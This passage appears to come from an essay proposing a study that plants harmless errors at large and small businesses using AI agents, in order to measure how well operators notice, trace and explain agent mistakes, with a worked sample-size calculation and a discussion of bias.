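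This survey wouldn't include small operators. To study them, researchers would need to plant errors, since they can't count real errors that nobody has discovered. They could recruit large and small operators that use agents for similar work, such as handling orders, and set traps that would cause a harmless mistake. For instance, they could place a fake order for a test product whose stock column lacks a unit. Operators would agree to the test in advance but wouldn't know when or where the traps would appear.

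For every planted error, the researchers would record:

- whether the operator noticed it, and after how many days;
- whether the operator linked it to the right agent and run;
- whether the operator's explanation matched the real cause, which the researchers would know;
- whether the operator could say how many runs had the same fault, and out of how many.

A comparison should include errors that are easy to notice, such as a failed payment, and errors that are easy to miss, such as a wrong unit. Otherwise a large operator might seem better at tracking errors only because its errors set off more alarms.

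The study wouldn't have to be enormous. Suppose large operators notice 60 per cent of the planted errors and small ones 40 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group would need about

(1.96 × √0.5 + 0.84 × √0.48)² / 0.2² ≈ 97 errors.

That assumes one error per operator. Planting ten at each would require fewer operators but more errors, because errors at the same business tend to be caught or missed together. A florist who reads her logs, for example, will catch several. If the correlation between two errors at one operator is 0.3, the required number of errors rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. Each group would then need about 359 errors, spread across 36 operators.

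Operators who knew about the study would probably check more carefully than usual, so the results would be too optimistic for both groups. Careful businesses would also be more likely to volunteer, and the florist might not.

The researchers could separate the effect of size from the effect of record-keeping by giving a random half of the small operators free logging and a separate login for their agent. If those operators then tracked errors about as well as the large ones, the main problem would be missing records, which are cheap to fix. If they still noticed few errors, somebody would have to pay people to look for them.
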